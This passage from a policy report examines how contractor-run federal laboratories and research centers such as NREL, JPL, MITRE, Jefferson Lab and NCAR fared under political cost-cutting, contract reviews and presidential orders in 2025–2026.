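Cole's status doesn't change, because she was already an at-will employee. To affect her job, the president would have to use Battelle's contract. The administration has been using federal contracts to enforce employment policies. *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) reported in November that those efforts had avoided further judicial scrutiny for the moment.

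### Lewis and Michaels on who restrains a president

In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), the political scientist David Lewis used data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997 to study whether the way Congress designs an agency limits what presidents can do with it. When Congress and the president were politically opposed, Congress was more likely to insulate new agencies from the president, using devices such as independent commissions, fixed terms, and limits on how many members could belong to one party. Agencies with such features tended to last longer.

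Lewis also found, in a 2002 article, that roughly 60% of the agencies created in that period had since closed, and that closure was more likely when political opponents took power. So turnover is a threat, and formal structure can reduce it. But an agency can survive while its reports get weaker, and Congress may insulate the agencies it would have defended anyway. The *Slaughter* ruling has also removed one of the protections he studied, fixed terms that a president could not cut short at will.

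Contractor-run laboratories do not fit his theory well. Most began with an executive agency's contract, and few have a statute that limits the president's control. Their long survival must owe more to factors he did not measure, such as expensive facilities and support from New Mexico's senators.

In *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008), Lewis found that federal programs under career managers received better scores from George W. Bush's budget office than those under political appointees, partly because career managers had more experience in their agencies and stayed longer. The scores measured management, so they offer little evidence about whether anyone suppressed a finding, but they support the view that continuity has value whichever party is in power.

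Jon Michaels, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues more directly against contracting in *Constitutional Coup* (2017). He argues that three groups restrain one another inside the government: political appointees, civil servants with secure jobs, and members of the public who comment, complain and sue. Civil servants can tell an appointee that an order is illegal or unsupported by the evidence, but a contractor who hopes for more business from the same appointee has good reason to keep quiet. Outsourcing therefore gives political leaders more power, even when they present it as a way to save money.

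His evidence comes mostly from legal history and individual cases of outsourcing, so it can't show how often contractors give in. He also sees at-will dismissal of civil servants as part of the same trend, so by his argument Schedule Policy/Career and a laboratory contract weaken the same restraint.

Supporters of a stronger presidency argue that civil servants should not act as a check at all. Kupor told reporters in June 2026 that the new schedule was partly about "a restoration, in our mind, of the democratic process," because voters elect the president but not the staff. Michaels could answer that Congress is elected too and passed the civil service laws. The dispute is about whether an employee who resists an appointee is defending the law or obstructing a policy that voters chose, and the answer will differ from case to case.

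Another reply is that a research laboratory is not a typical contractor, and that a university may resist its sponsor, as Johns Hopkins did over Ellis Johnson. The power grid study at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory fits Michaels's theory better, but career officials in Washington couldn't get the delayed reports released either. Their secure jobs let them object or resign with some dignity, but Michaels's theory requires more than that.

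### Pay and hiring speed

Contractor employment also allows higher pay, whether or not it gives political protection. In 2026 the ordinary federal pay scale stopped just under $200,000 a year. A contractor can pay a scarce specialist much more, and the government will reimburse each employee's pay up to a limit above $600,000. A 2017 Congressional Budget Office study found that federal workers with a doctorate or professional degree earned 24% less in wages than similar private employees. Better federal benefits narrowed the gap in total compensation to 18%. The study did not examine laboratory contractors separately.

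The government can make exceptions to federal pay limits. In August 2026 OPM finalized a rule allowing special pay for up to 400 national security posts, as Sandiford (2026) reported in *400 federal positions will now earn salaries of $400,000*. An agency that needs a few dozen experts might be able to hire them this way without a contractor, but the rule would not cover enough posts to staff a laboratory the size of Sandia.

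Federal hiring took about 100 days on average in the early 2020s. Contractors that run laboratories don't have to follow the government's rules on advertising jobs and ranking applicants, so they can probably hire faster, though there are no good figures comparing the two for similar scientists. The advantage is smaller for classified work, because federal and contractor employees both have to wait for a clearance.

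These are reasonable grounds for using a contractor, and they resemble those officials gave in the 1940s. But political decisions can still affect contractor employees. In December 2010 Barack Obama's energy secretary, Steven Chu, froze pay for two years at his department's contractor-run sites to match a freeze on federal salaries.

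## Federal cost-cutting at contractor-run centers, 2025–2026

Between September 2024 and January 2026, the number of federal employees fell by 9.9%, from 2,313,216 to 2,084,618, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026). Most of the decline came after President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in practice for its first months. The administration also sought savings at contractor-run centers, but their scientists were not on the federal payroll. If being run by a contractor protects jobs, these centers should have lost a smaller share of their staff, or at least lost them later.

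### Which cuts could reach an operator's staff

The first cost-cutting measures applied only to federal employees. On January 28, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) offered most of them the chance to resign and keep their pay until the end of September, usually without working. In mid-February, agencies began dismissing employees on probation. The Energy Department wrote to those it dismissed that, following OPM's instructions, it had found that keeping them was not in the public interest. Early press reports put the department's dismissals at 1,200 to 2,000, but it later told a court that the number was 555.

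The first wave of dismissals included more than 300 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Officials reversed nearly all of these within days. Engineers at Sandia and Los Alamos kept their jobs because neither the resignation offer nor the dismissals applied to contractor staff.

Agencies could affect those engineers' jobs only through stop-work orders, contract cuts and smaller budget requests, and the operator would then decide whom to keep.

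Contractor employees can also be worse off than federal employees, as they were in the government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025. Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Newport News, Virginia, stayed open at first on money left over from the previous year. WHRO's *Jefferson Lab to lay off at least 46 employees in early 2026* (2025) reported that the money would last until October 28, after which the lab planned to furlough 900 people. A few dozen would stay to keep the accelerator cold, since warming it up is complicated and expensive. The lab's director, Jens Dilling, said his staff would get no back pay because the government pays the lab only for hours employees record. The law that ended the shutdown on November 12 gave federal employees back pay.

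### The order to review contracts

On February 26, 2025, Trump signed *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on federal contracts and grants. It gave each agency head 30 days to work with the agency's DOGE team leader to review existing contracts. Where the law allowed, agency heads were to end or change contracts to reduce spending or to redirect it in ways that would "promote efficiency and advance the policies of my Administration." An agency could therefore cancel a well-run contract because its subject was out of favor.

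The order directed agencies to start with money for educational institutions and foreign entities. It excluded spending on the military, intelligence, law enforcement, immigration enforcement and public safety, and agency heads could exempt other contracts in writing. It did not mention FFRDCs. Its definition of a covered contract was broad enough to include the Energy Department's civilian laboratories, but the weapons laboratories had a good claim to the military exception.

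Agencies also had to build a system that recorded every payment under these contracts, with a short written justification from the employee who approved it. An agency head could pause any payment that lacked a justification. A long pause could stop a center's work without anyone formally ending its contract.

Agencies could already end most contracts for their own convenience, so the order gave them little new legal power. It added a deadline, the involvement of a DOGE official and an instruction from the president. Operators gained no right to sue under it.

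### The job losses compared

The counts below mix layoffs with voluntary departures, so they support only a rough comparison.

| Employer | Date | Starting workforce | Jobs lost | Share | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department (federal staff on probation) | February 2025 | About 15,000 to 17,000 | 555 | 3% to 4% | Not in the public interest to keep them |
| NASA (federal staff) | 2025 | About 18,000 | About 3,870 | About 21% | Resignation offers |
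| MITRE | By June 2025 | About 10,000 | 442 | About 4% | Review of costs, value and capabilities |
| National Renewable Energy Laboratory | May 2025 | 3,675 | 114 | About 3% | Stop-work orders, federal directives, budget shifts |
| The same laboratory, renamed | February 2026 | 3,675 in early 2025 | 134 | Almost 4% | Funding levels and department priorities |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | February and November 2024 | Not given | More than 850 | 8%, then 5% | Mainly doubts about a Mars mission |
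| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | October 2025 | About 5,000 | About 550 | 11% | Reorganization |
| Jefferson Lab | October 2025 to February 2026 | About 930 | About 65 | 7% | Restructuring for new research |

The starting figures for Jefferson Lab and for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2025 are calculated from the other two columns. Jefferson Lab later confirmed the percentage but not the number. The Energy Department's row leaves out employees who accepted the resignation offers, so it understates the department's total loss.

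It is unclear how many people left the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the one national laboratory with federal staff. Its researchers were subject to the resignation offers and the probationary dismissals, while staff at the other sixteen were not. A reliable count of departures would be the closest available test of whether contractor operation protects laboratory staff from political turnover.

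The Energy Department's first dismissals did not affect contractors' staff. The renewable energy laboratory's first layoffs came in May, almost three months after the department began dismissing its own employees. The laboratory linked the layoffs to orders and funding.

MITRE was an exception to that sequence, because agencies began canceling its contracts in late January 2025, before the mass dismissals of probationary staff. Its centers depend on many separate orders from government offices, and an office can cancel an order in a day, whereas closing a laboratory with an accelerator and hundreds of staff takes longer.

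### The renewable energy laboratory

Of the laboratories compared here, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory had the clearest political reason to expect cuts. The White House's fiscal 2026 budget request proposed canceling more than $15 billion in what it called "Green New Scam funds." It would have cut the laboratory's budget by 56%, from $686 million to $299 million, according to Energy Central's *DOE's national labs reportedly consider layoffs amid budget cuts*.

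The National Renewable Energy Laboratory laid off 114 people in May 2025, before Congress had acted on that request. Reuters put the loss at about 3% of the workforce. In The Hill's *More than 100 fired from National Renewable Energy Lab*, a spokesperson blamed "stop work orders from federal agencies," new directives and budget changes. The laboratory would not say which orders it had received.

In a second round on February 9, 2026, the laboratory dismissed 134 people in research and operations. Its spokesman told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the aim was to match "existing and projected funding levels" and the department's priorities. CPR News' *National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than 130* (2026) reports that a termination letter seen by a reporter also mentioned budget uncertainty and program shifts. The two rounds removed 248 people, or 6.7% of the early 2025 workforce.

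The operator, as the employer, made the first layoffs, although CPR News attributed them to the Energy Department. Being employed by the operator did little to protect staff once it had less paid work for them. Colleagues told The Colorado Sun that several of those who left had spent decades in their fields and that others were promising young researchers.

Between the two rounds, the Department of Energy renamed the laboratory the National Laboratory of the Rockies. In the department's press release, *Energy Department Renames NREL "National Lab of the Rockies"* (2025), Assistant Secretary Audrey Robertson said, "We are no longer picking and choosing energy sources." The release also included a statement from the laboratory's director, Jud Virden, an employee of its operator, who welcomed what he called a broader mission in applied energy research.

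The department made the new name effective immediately, since a name change, unlike a change of mission, requires no public notice. Staff and outside customers could tell from the name where funding was likely to go.

### Cuts that began before Trump returned

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, lost a larger share of its staff than the renewable energy laboratory did, but its layoffs began under President Biden. SpacePolicyOnline's *JPL Lays Off Another 550 Workers* (2025) reports that JPL dismissed 8% of its workforce in February 2024 and another 5% that November. The first round was mainly due to doubt about Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring Martian rocks to Earth. The mission was late, its estimated cost had reached $11 billion, and Congress was losing patience. Biden's NASA administrator left the decision on its future to the next administration, which proposed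 ending it.

In October 2025 the laboratory announced about 550 more layoffs. Its director, Dave Gallagher, said they were part of a reorganization that had begun in July and were unrelated to the government shutdown. The California Tech's *Further JPL Layoffs Amid Continued NASA Uncertainty* (2025) counted this as the fourth major reduction in two years.

Experts disagreed about the cause. John Logsdon, founder of the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, told Physics World that the layoffs resulted directly from Trump's approach to science. Thomas Zurbuchen, a former head of science at NASA, was also worried, but he told SpacePolicyOnline that the laboratory had grown to more than 7,000 people, far more than its missions needed, and that some shrinkage was inevitable.

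Both explanations are plausible. The White House had asked for a 47% cut to NASA's science budget, which gave managers good reason to expect less work. But committees in both houses of Congress had already rejected cuts on that scale, and Mars Sample Return would have been in trouble under any president. Some of the 550 job losses, but not all, should therefore be counted as political cuts.

The California Institute of Technology, not NASA, decides whom the Jet Propulsion Laboratory employs. That independence had little effect on how many jobs were lost, because staffing decisions depend largely on the money expected from NASA, according to SpacePolicyOnline. The laboratory's workforce shrank by about a quarter between December 2023 and October 2025, including voluntary departures. NASA's own workforce fell by a similar proportion in a much shorter time, mostly through resignations. Some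 of those who resigned must have done so because they feared a layoff.

Fermilab also began cutting staff before 2025, laying off about 2.5% of its employees in November 2024, some months after a period of limited operations. WTTW News' *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop* later reported buyouts at both Illinois laboratories, which faced proposed funding cuts of 9.3% at Fermilab and 18.7% at Argonne.

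### MITRE's layoffs

On April 2, 2025, MITRE told Virginia officials that it would cut 442 jobs at its McLean campus by June 3. DOGE claimed to have canceled 11 MITRE contracts worth $28.5 million, according to a contract-tracking company cited in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts* (JoJack, 2025). The customers, none of them military agencies, included the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration, the National Institutes of Health and parts of the Department of Homeland Security.

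Reporters had found many errors in DOGE's figures, so the $28.5 million is uncertain. If correct, it amounts to about $64,000 per lost job, less than an engineer costs in a year. MITRE may have expected further cancellations or had other reasons to shrink. In its public statement, MITRE said only that it regularly reviewed its costs, value and technical capabilities.

Other federal contractors cut staff in the same weeks. Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) listed 506 layoffs at DAI Global, a foreign aid contractor, 183 at the American Institutes for Research and 123 at Peraton, a technology company. MITRE was also on the list, so its special status as an operator of research centers evidently did not protect it from layoffs.

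### The list of software vulnerabilities

Two weeks after MITRE announced its layoffs, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which MITRE runs, almost lost its funding. The program gives each publicly known software security flaw its own number. Companies and governments use the numbers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw and to decide which repairs are urgent. Hundreds of organizations can assign numbers, but MITRE runs the list for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

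On April 15, 2025, MITRE's vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the program's board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. The letter apparently leaked. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the existing list would stay online but get no new entries after the contract ended. Security specialists were alarmed, because a list that misses new flaws soon becomes useless.

CISA extended the contract for 11 months, hours before it was due to expire. According to The Record, the $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until March 16, 2026, so the agency did not have to negotiate a new agreement. Some members of the program's board had meanwhile announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to run the list without relying on a single government.

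MITRE said the government had found "incremental funding" to keep the program going. But in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman wrote for CISA that there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue," and that it was resolved before any lapse. The CVE Foundation's *CISA Statement on CVE* (2025) dates Hartman's statement to April 23, a week after the extension.

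The evidence that the episode was a DOGE cut is weak, although CISA was losing staff and money at the time. People close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been settled at the last minute. Pete Allor, a member of the board, later said that the list had long competed for whatever was left in CISA's budget. Ordinary delay by an agency in turmoil would explain the facts about as well as a decision to end the program.

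In either case, MITRE could not protect the list alone. It had decades of experience and its staff did not work for politicians, but it still planned to stop adding entries the day its contract ended. Users around the world pressed for the work to continue, and they heard about the problem only because of the letter.

The CVE program's funding later became more secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that the board heard on January 21, 2026, that there would be no "funding cliff" in March. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and sources said the program now had a protected place in CISA's budget.

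The new terms are secret, even from the board. One member asked for the contract several times, and MITRE refused on legal grounds. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the protection lasts or what CISA can demand in return. The European Union's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own system, which it had already begun work on.

### Jefferson Lab's canceled competition

Jefferson Lab was cutting staff while still uncertain who would run it. A company owned by the Southeastern Universities Research Association held the contract, which was due to expire on May 31, 2025. The Energy Department opened a competition under Biden and asked for bids in July 2024. It hoped to choose a winner in March 2025.

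The Department of Energy canceled the competition on February 28, 2025, a date its *Contract Opportunities Notices* confirms. Janney (2025), in *Energy Department extends contract for operator of Jefferson Lab*, quotes the notice's explanation that parts of the work description and bid criteria did not "align with the priorities of the current administration," as Trump's executive orders defined them. The notice did not name the orders. On March 27, Energy Secretary Chris Wright extended the existing contract by a year.

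Prospective bidders later asked the Department of Energy what had been wrong, because the answer would help them write better proposals. The department's *Questions and Answers* repeated the earlier reason almost word for word and cited the purchasing rule that lets an agency reject all bids. One bidder asked whether top managers would now have to be US citizens, and the department replied that no such requirement existed at the time.

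The second request for bids provides little evidence for the theory that the first contained diversity requirements that Trump opposed. The Department of Energy's *RFP Cover Letter* (2025), dated July 29, told bidders that officials would ignore a standard statement about affirmative action in the government's contractor database. That fits the theory, but the database is for contractors in general, not specifically for this laboratory's bidders.

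A change of scientific mission seems less likely. The department still wanted the laboratory to do nuclear physics and to expand into other research around a new center for scientific data, the High Performance Data Facility. Biden's officials had given the laboratory that project in 2023. Trump's budget request, however, included no money for the facility.

Later accounts made the reason less clear. WVTF's *Virginia Tech awarded contract to help operate Jefferson Lab* reported that the laboratory had been out of line with the department's priorities, whereas the notice criticized the government's own request for bids. Sean Hearne, who heads the new operator, said none of the first bidders had met the administration's needs. The department has given no example to support either version. Its stated reason shows that the decision was political in a broad sense, but not which policy was involved.

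### Job losses and a new operator at Jefferson Lab

On August 11, 2025, two weeks after the second competition opened, Dilling told his staff that he wanted about 65 of them, or 7%, to resign. He had been director for 42 days. WHRO (2025) reported that he described the decision as internal and separate from federal cuts. He also said that he wanted the laboratory to be "robust against what's happening in the political world," which suggests that he was at least thinking about politics. The fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut nuclear physics, the laboratory's main source of money, by 8%.

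The laboratory approved only 19 resignations, so it planned at least 46 layoffs for January 2026. Managers would rate employees on length of service and performance, but give more weight to rare skills and to how much the laboratory's main work depended on each person's job. They would share their decisions with the Energy Department. Those who left would get severance pay of up to $50,000.

Dilling said in October that some employees were doing work that the laboratory was no longer "paid to do." Restructuring under a new director could plausibly explain the reductions without politics, but a director whose employer is bidding to keep its contract has a strong interest in matching the staff to what the sponsor wants to buy. The terms of the competition also required the winner to keep the workforce, apart from some managers, as long as money was available, so any reduction before the handover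 left the next operator with fewer people to keep.

On March 31, 2026, the department announced that the winner was SURATech, a joint venture of the same universities' association and Virginia Tech. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contract to Manage and Operate Thomas Jefferson National* (2026), the contract runs for five years from June 1 and can be extended by up to 15 more. The fee is capped at $4.117 million a year for the first five years, about 1.7% of the laboratory's $238 million annual budget.

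Dilling stayed as director and promised that every current employee would keep a job through the transition. Janney (2026), in *New details emerge on Jefferson Lab transition in June*, put the contract's value at $1.83 billion and reported that the laboratory called its 7% reduction unrelated to the new contract. The data facility should now open around fiscal 2030 or 2031.

The canceled competition caused about a year of uncertainty at the laboratory, which ended up with an operator much like the old one. The remaining staff had the same director and, for at least a year, equivalent pay. But the department showed that it can restart the selection of an operator after an election with almost no explanation.

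### What the president requested and what Congress passed

Operators began cutting jobs long before Congress decided on the fiscal 2026 budget. The budget request would have cut the laboratories' funding by $2.75 billion, or 11%, from its 2024 level, according to a letter from senators published that July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025). According to the letter, Wright had told Congress he was "very open" to smaller cuts.

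The same month, Michael Witherell, director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told his staff in a video that reductions were "unavoidable" (Marshall, 2025, *'Unavoidable' layoffs coming to DOE lab*). In August, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory decided to eliminate 130 positions because of budget uncertainty. Forty were vacant, and the laboratory hoped to remove the other 90 through attrition and voluntary departures (Marshall, 2025, *DOE lab to slash 130 jobs as Trump budget cuts loom*). The administration had asked Congress to cut the laboratory's funding by more than 30%.

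Congress had not cut funding when these plans appeared. In March 2025 it had extended most funding for the rest of that fiscal year at close to the previous level, but without the detailed instructions that normally accompany a spending law. This gave agencies more freedom to move money between programs, so an agency could cut one program deeply while its total budget stayed level.

Congress then rejected most of the science cuts for fiscal 2026. A law that Trump signed on January 23, 2026, gave the Energy Department's Office of Science about $8.4 billion, up from $8.24 billion the year before. The White House had requested $7.1 billion. NASA's science programs got $7.25 billion instead of the proposed $3.9 billion, although Congress agreed to end Mars Sample Return in its existing form.

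These decisions protected laboratories more than contractor management did. The same NASA budget pays for science at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Caltech employs the staff, and at the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, where many of the scientists are civil servants. Energy Central reported in July 2025 that the renewable energy and Pacific Northwest laboratories were each considering up to 1,000 layoffs. Neither is known to have cut nearly that many, most likely because they kept some of the money they had feared losing.

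The help from Congress came too late for people who had already left, and it didn't settle how each agency would divide its money. Seventeen days after Trump signed the spending law, the National Laboratory of the Rockies dismissed 134 employees and still cited the Energy Department's priorities as a reason. The White House again sought deep cuts to NASA's science for fiscal 2027.

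## The attempt to break up NCAR, and presidential orders addressed to contractors, 2025–2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, a more drastic step than a budget cut, which usually leaves a center intact. NCAR studies weather, climate and solar storms, and its research helps forecast hurricanes and model wildfires. The National Science Foundation (NSF) founded the center in 1960 and sponsors it as an FFRDC.

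The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has always run NCAR. The center employs about 800 scientists and engineers (Pampuro, *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab*). UCAR works under a cooperative agreement, a form of federal financial assistance, whereas Sandia's operator has a procurement contract. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that less than three years earlier NSF had renewed UCAR's agreement through 2028 without any objections.

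### From a budget office memo to a transfer

The first part of NCAR the administration tried to remove was its supercomputing center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, which opened in 2012. The center served 3,752 researchers in a single year, and federal weather forecasters and the armed services use the models that run there. Sixty UCAR employees operate it full-time, at a cost of nearly $30 million a year. NSF paid for the building, but UCAR holds the title. These details, and most of what is known about the decision to remove the center, come from the *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* that the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado issued on June 1, 2026.

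The White House budget office was already considering a breakup in November 2025. A November 19 memo to its director, Russell Vought, proposed making some of NCAR's facilities independent or merging them into other organizations, and singled out the supercomputing center. NSF would first ask the public and affected agencies for information.

On December 16, Vought announced on social media that NSF would break up NCAR. He called the center "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country," ABC News reported, and promised to move any vital activities elsewhere. Nobody had warned NCAR or UCAR. In a statement that day, UCAR (2025) referred only to "reports" of the plan.

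NSF published its request for ideas on January 23, 2026, with a deadline of March 13. *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research* (Freedman, 2026) reports that the request supported NCAR's weather programs but did not mention continuing its climate research. James Hurrell, a former director of NCAR, and several colleagues replied that dismantling the center in any form would be against the national interest.

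On February 4, without waiting for the answers, NSF's acting chief of staff told officials to pursue transferring the supercomputing center to the University of Wyoming. Eight days later an NSF grants officer wrote to NCAR's director, Everette Joseph, that the agency "has decided to transfer stewardship." The officer told NCAR to revise its budget and operating plan and to work with the new operator, and barred NCAR and UCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without an NSF official's prior approval.

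NSF's public announcement, *Transitioning NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center operations*, was milder. It said the agency expected a third party to take over, consistent with the terms of UCAR's cooperative agreement. But when UCAR's leaders met an NSF program director, Steven Ellis, on March 11, he described the transfer as already decided. When they asked why, he answered, "Because NSF has said so." UCAR sued five days later.

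### What the judge found

In April UCAR asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are during a lawsuit. Judge R. Brooke Jackson, an Obama appointee, granted it on June 1.

The government argued mainly that the court had nothing to review yet. Courts can normally review an agency's decision only once it is final, and NSF said it was still planning. It had received no workable proposal from a new operator, and UCAR was still running the center under its current agreement. NSF's lawyers did not deny what the grants officer and Ellis had said, but argued that UCAR might have misinterpreted it. They also claimed a general interest in letting the agency use its discretion. The University of Wyoming filed a brief supporting NSF, arguing that the university could take over UCAR's contracts for the center.

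Jackson thought the February letter left no room for misinterpretation. The officer who signed it had the authority to end UCAR's agreement in whole or in part, and NSF had announced the transfer on its website the same day. He treated the choice of a new operator as a separate decision that NSF could make later, so UCAR could go to court without waiting for it.

He then found that NSF had probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The act lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, so an agency normally has to give a reasonable explanation for what it decides. NSF's only explanation was its "review and restructuring effort," and it had never complained about how UCAR ran the supercomputers.

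Internal messages suggested two possible reasons for the decision, UCAR's diversity programs and the use of its research to support climate policies. Jackson could not uphold the decision on those grounds because NSF had never publicly relied on them. He also doubted that the reasons made sense, since NSF planned to leave the research with UCAR and transfer only the operation and maintenance of the machines.

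The second failure was procedural. NSF asked for comments and promised to use them, but made its decision a month before the deadline. It received about 2,500 responses totaling nearly 4,000 pages, and admitted that it had not yet properly considered them.

### Where the protection came from

In her ruling, Jackson mentioned NCAR's FFRDC status only as background and did not rely on the FFRDC requirements for reviewing or ending a center. Those rules protect a whole center's status and mission, but NSF was removing one facility from a center that would continue to exist.

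The cooperative agreement made UCAR responsible for the supercomputing center, so the new demands in the February letter changed UCAR's legal obligations. This helped UCAR prove that the decision was final. But the agreement let NSF order UCAR to hand over the building, and NSF's standard terms let a grants officer end part of the agreement.

UCAR's protection therefore came from administrative law that applies to federal decisions generally. In its motion, UCAR (2026) had also claimed that NSF lacked authority to order the transfer. Jackson needed to find only one likely violation to grant the injunction, so he did not rule on that claim or on UCAR's constitutional claim.

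Still, UCAR's separation from the government allowed it to sue. A federally staffed laboratory cannot take its own agency to court, although its employees or their union might. UCAR had its own president and lawyers, and Jackson counted the transfer's risks to UCAR's contracts, equipment and credit rating as harm. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, by contrast, had quietly taken its power grid study off its website.

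A contractor that runs an Energy Department laboratory might find it harder to use the same law, because disputes over procurement contracts usually go to special tribunals that mainly award money. Jackson's opinion doesn't discuss such contracts, so it gives the operators of Sandia and Fermilab little assurance that they could use that law.

The injunction also covers only the supercomputing center, although it stopped what Zhang (2026), in *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*, called a major part of the breakup effort. Jackson accepted that NSF might have reached the same decision after reading the comments. The agency could therefore read them, give a plausible reason and try again, and UCAR would then have a harder case to make.

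### The claim of retaliation against Colorado

UCAR alleged that the administration was using NCAR to punish Colorado. For months, President Trump had demanded the release of Tina Peters, a former county clerk in state prison for crimes connected with the 2020 election. On December 15, 2025, after a federal pardon failed to free her, he called Governor Jared Polis "weak and pathetic." Vought announced the breakup the next day.

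According to the complaint, the government also canceled $109 million in transportation funding for Colorado that day, while issuing hundreds of similar grants elsewhere in the country. A White House official said that Coloradans might be better served by a governor who wanted to work with Trump. Colorado Politics' *Judge blocks federal retaliation against Boulder climate agency* quotes UCAR calling itself and NCAR "collateral damage."

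That headline overstates the ruling. Jackson wrote that the evidence supported an inference that retaliation played at least some role, and that political or personal animus would make the decision unlawful. He did not find that retaliation was the motive, and his order would stand without that inference.

The budget office's memo suggests a motive other than retaliation, since officials were considering a breakup almost four weeks before Trump's remark. Vought's complaint about climate alarmism fits that explanation. But the memo doesn't rule out retaliation, because the pressure on Polis had begun months earlier and could have affected the timing of the announcement. Pampuro reported that Polis pardoned Peters on May 15, but the transfer plan was still in place when Jackson ruled.

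Either motive would be political, but the two put different people at risk. A center may reduce the risk of punishment for its findings by avoiding controversial climate research, but it can do nothing about a quarrel between the president and its state's governor.

### Departures before and after the ruling

The injunction came too late to keep some staff. Between December and April, eight people left the NCAR laboratory that supports the supercomputers, and at least half cited the organization's uncertain future. Another 16 employees left other UCAR laboratories and facilities after the end of January for similar reasons. Nine more resigned from a division that runs community programs, and some also mentioned the restructuring.

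A few of these 33 people would probably have left anyway, and the figures came from UCAR, which had to show the judge that it was suffering harm. But some of the jobs are unusually hard to fill. UCAR estimated that recruiting and training a replacement would take six months to three years, and three important posts advising supercomputer users were vacant.

Three days after the ruling, Waldman (2026) reported in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* that NCAR equipment had been up for sale and that several critical projects were on hold, possibly permanently. Even if a court stops NSF from taking the supercomputers, engineers can still leave for more secure jobs.

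In August an environmental group filed a second federal lawsuit, which seeks to stop the administration from closing NCAR (Heltzell, 2026, *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR*). It is unclear whether the government appealed the June injunction.

UCAR's president, Antonio Busalacchi, handed over to an interim successor, Eric Barron, in May. UCAR (2026) said Busalacchi was leaving three months early because of his health, so his departure is not evidence of political pressure.

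The reported departure of NCAR's director is harder to interpret. An online petition, *Demand Transparency from UCAR on the Dismissal of NCAR Director* (2026), states that letters from Barron and Joseph on November 9 announced Joseph's dismissal, and that his last day was November 13. *NSF NCAR Director term extended to 2029* (Snider, 2024) reports that UCAR had extended his term to February 2029. The petition does not reliably confirm that UCAR dismissed him, and its organizers were asking for the cause. If the account is right, UCAR, the operator that had gone to court to defend NCAR, dismissed Joseph, but the account does not show that NSF or the White House was involved.

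### Executive Order 14438

On November 20, 2026, Trump signed an order that affects what contractors may tell Congress. Democrats had won control of both houses and were due to take over on January 3, 2027. They planned to investigate federal contracts, including those of companies linked to Trump's family, according to *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. That week the White House counsel had also told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

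Executive Order 14438 requires contractors and subcontractors to immediately notify the White House and the agency they work for when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, even if the request does not seek confidential material. They must then follow any instruction to withhold communications that officials consider subject to executive privilege, the president's qualified right to keep some executive branch information confidential.

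If a contractor doesn't comply, its agency must consider ending its contracts or excluding it from federal work. The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026), notes that the penalties are discretionary and that the budget office still has to write guidance.

The Associated Press reported that the order applies to all contractors. Neither its account nor the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) describes an exemption for research centers. The operators of Sandia, Los Alamos and the Pentagon's study centers should therefore assume that it covers them. The order may not cover UCAR's work at NCAR, because the order refers to contractors and UCAR receives federal assistance for that work under a cooperative agreement.

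Suppose that in February 2027 a House committee asks Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for its emails with the Energy Department about a delayed report on methane. Battelle would have to tell the White House and the department at once, and withhold any emails that officials decided were privileged. The committee could then subpoena those emails and, if Battelle still refused, begin contempt proceedings. If Battelle gave them to the committee, the department would have to consider ending the contract.

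This could weaken congressional inquiries like the House Science Committee's into the power grid study, which are one of the few outside checks on political pressure. Under the new order, an administration would learn of such an inquiry immediately and could try to withhold the drafts and messages that showed who had changed a report. The order covers only inquiries from Congress, so reporters and courts can still seek the same documents.

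The order does not define "congressional request." Arnold & Porter writes that the term could include informal questions and letters from members of the minority party, although the Justice Department has said that agencies need not answer individual members who lack a committee's authority. It might also include GAO requests, since GAO works for Congress.

Federal statutes still take precedence over the order. For example, the law requiring that the weapons laboratory directors' stockpile reports go to Congress should continue to apply. Contractor employees also keep their legal protection when they report wrongdoing to Congress. But an operator worried about its contract might discourage staff from talking to congressional offices at all.

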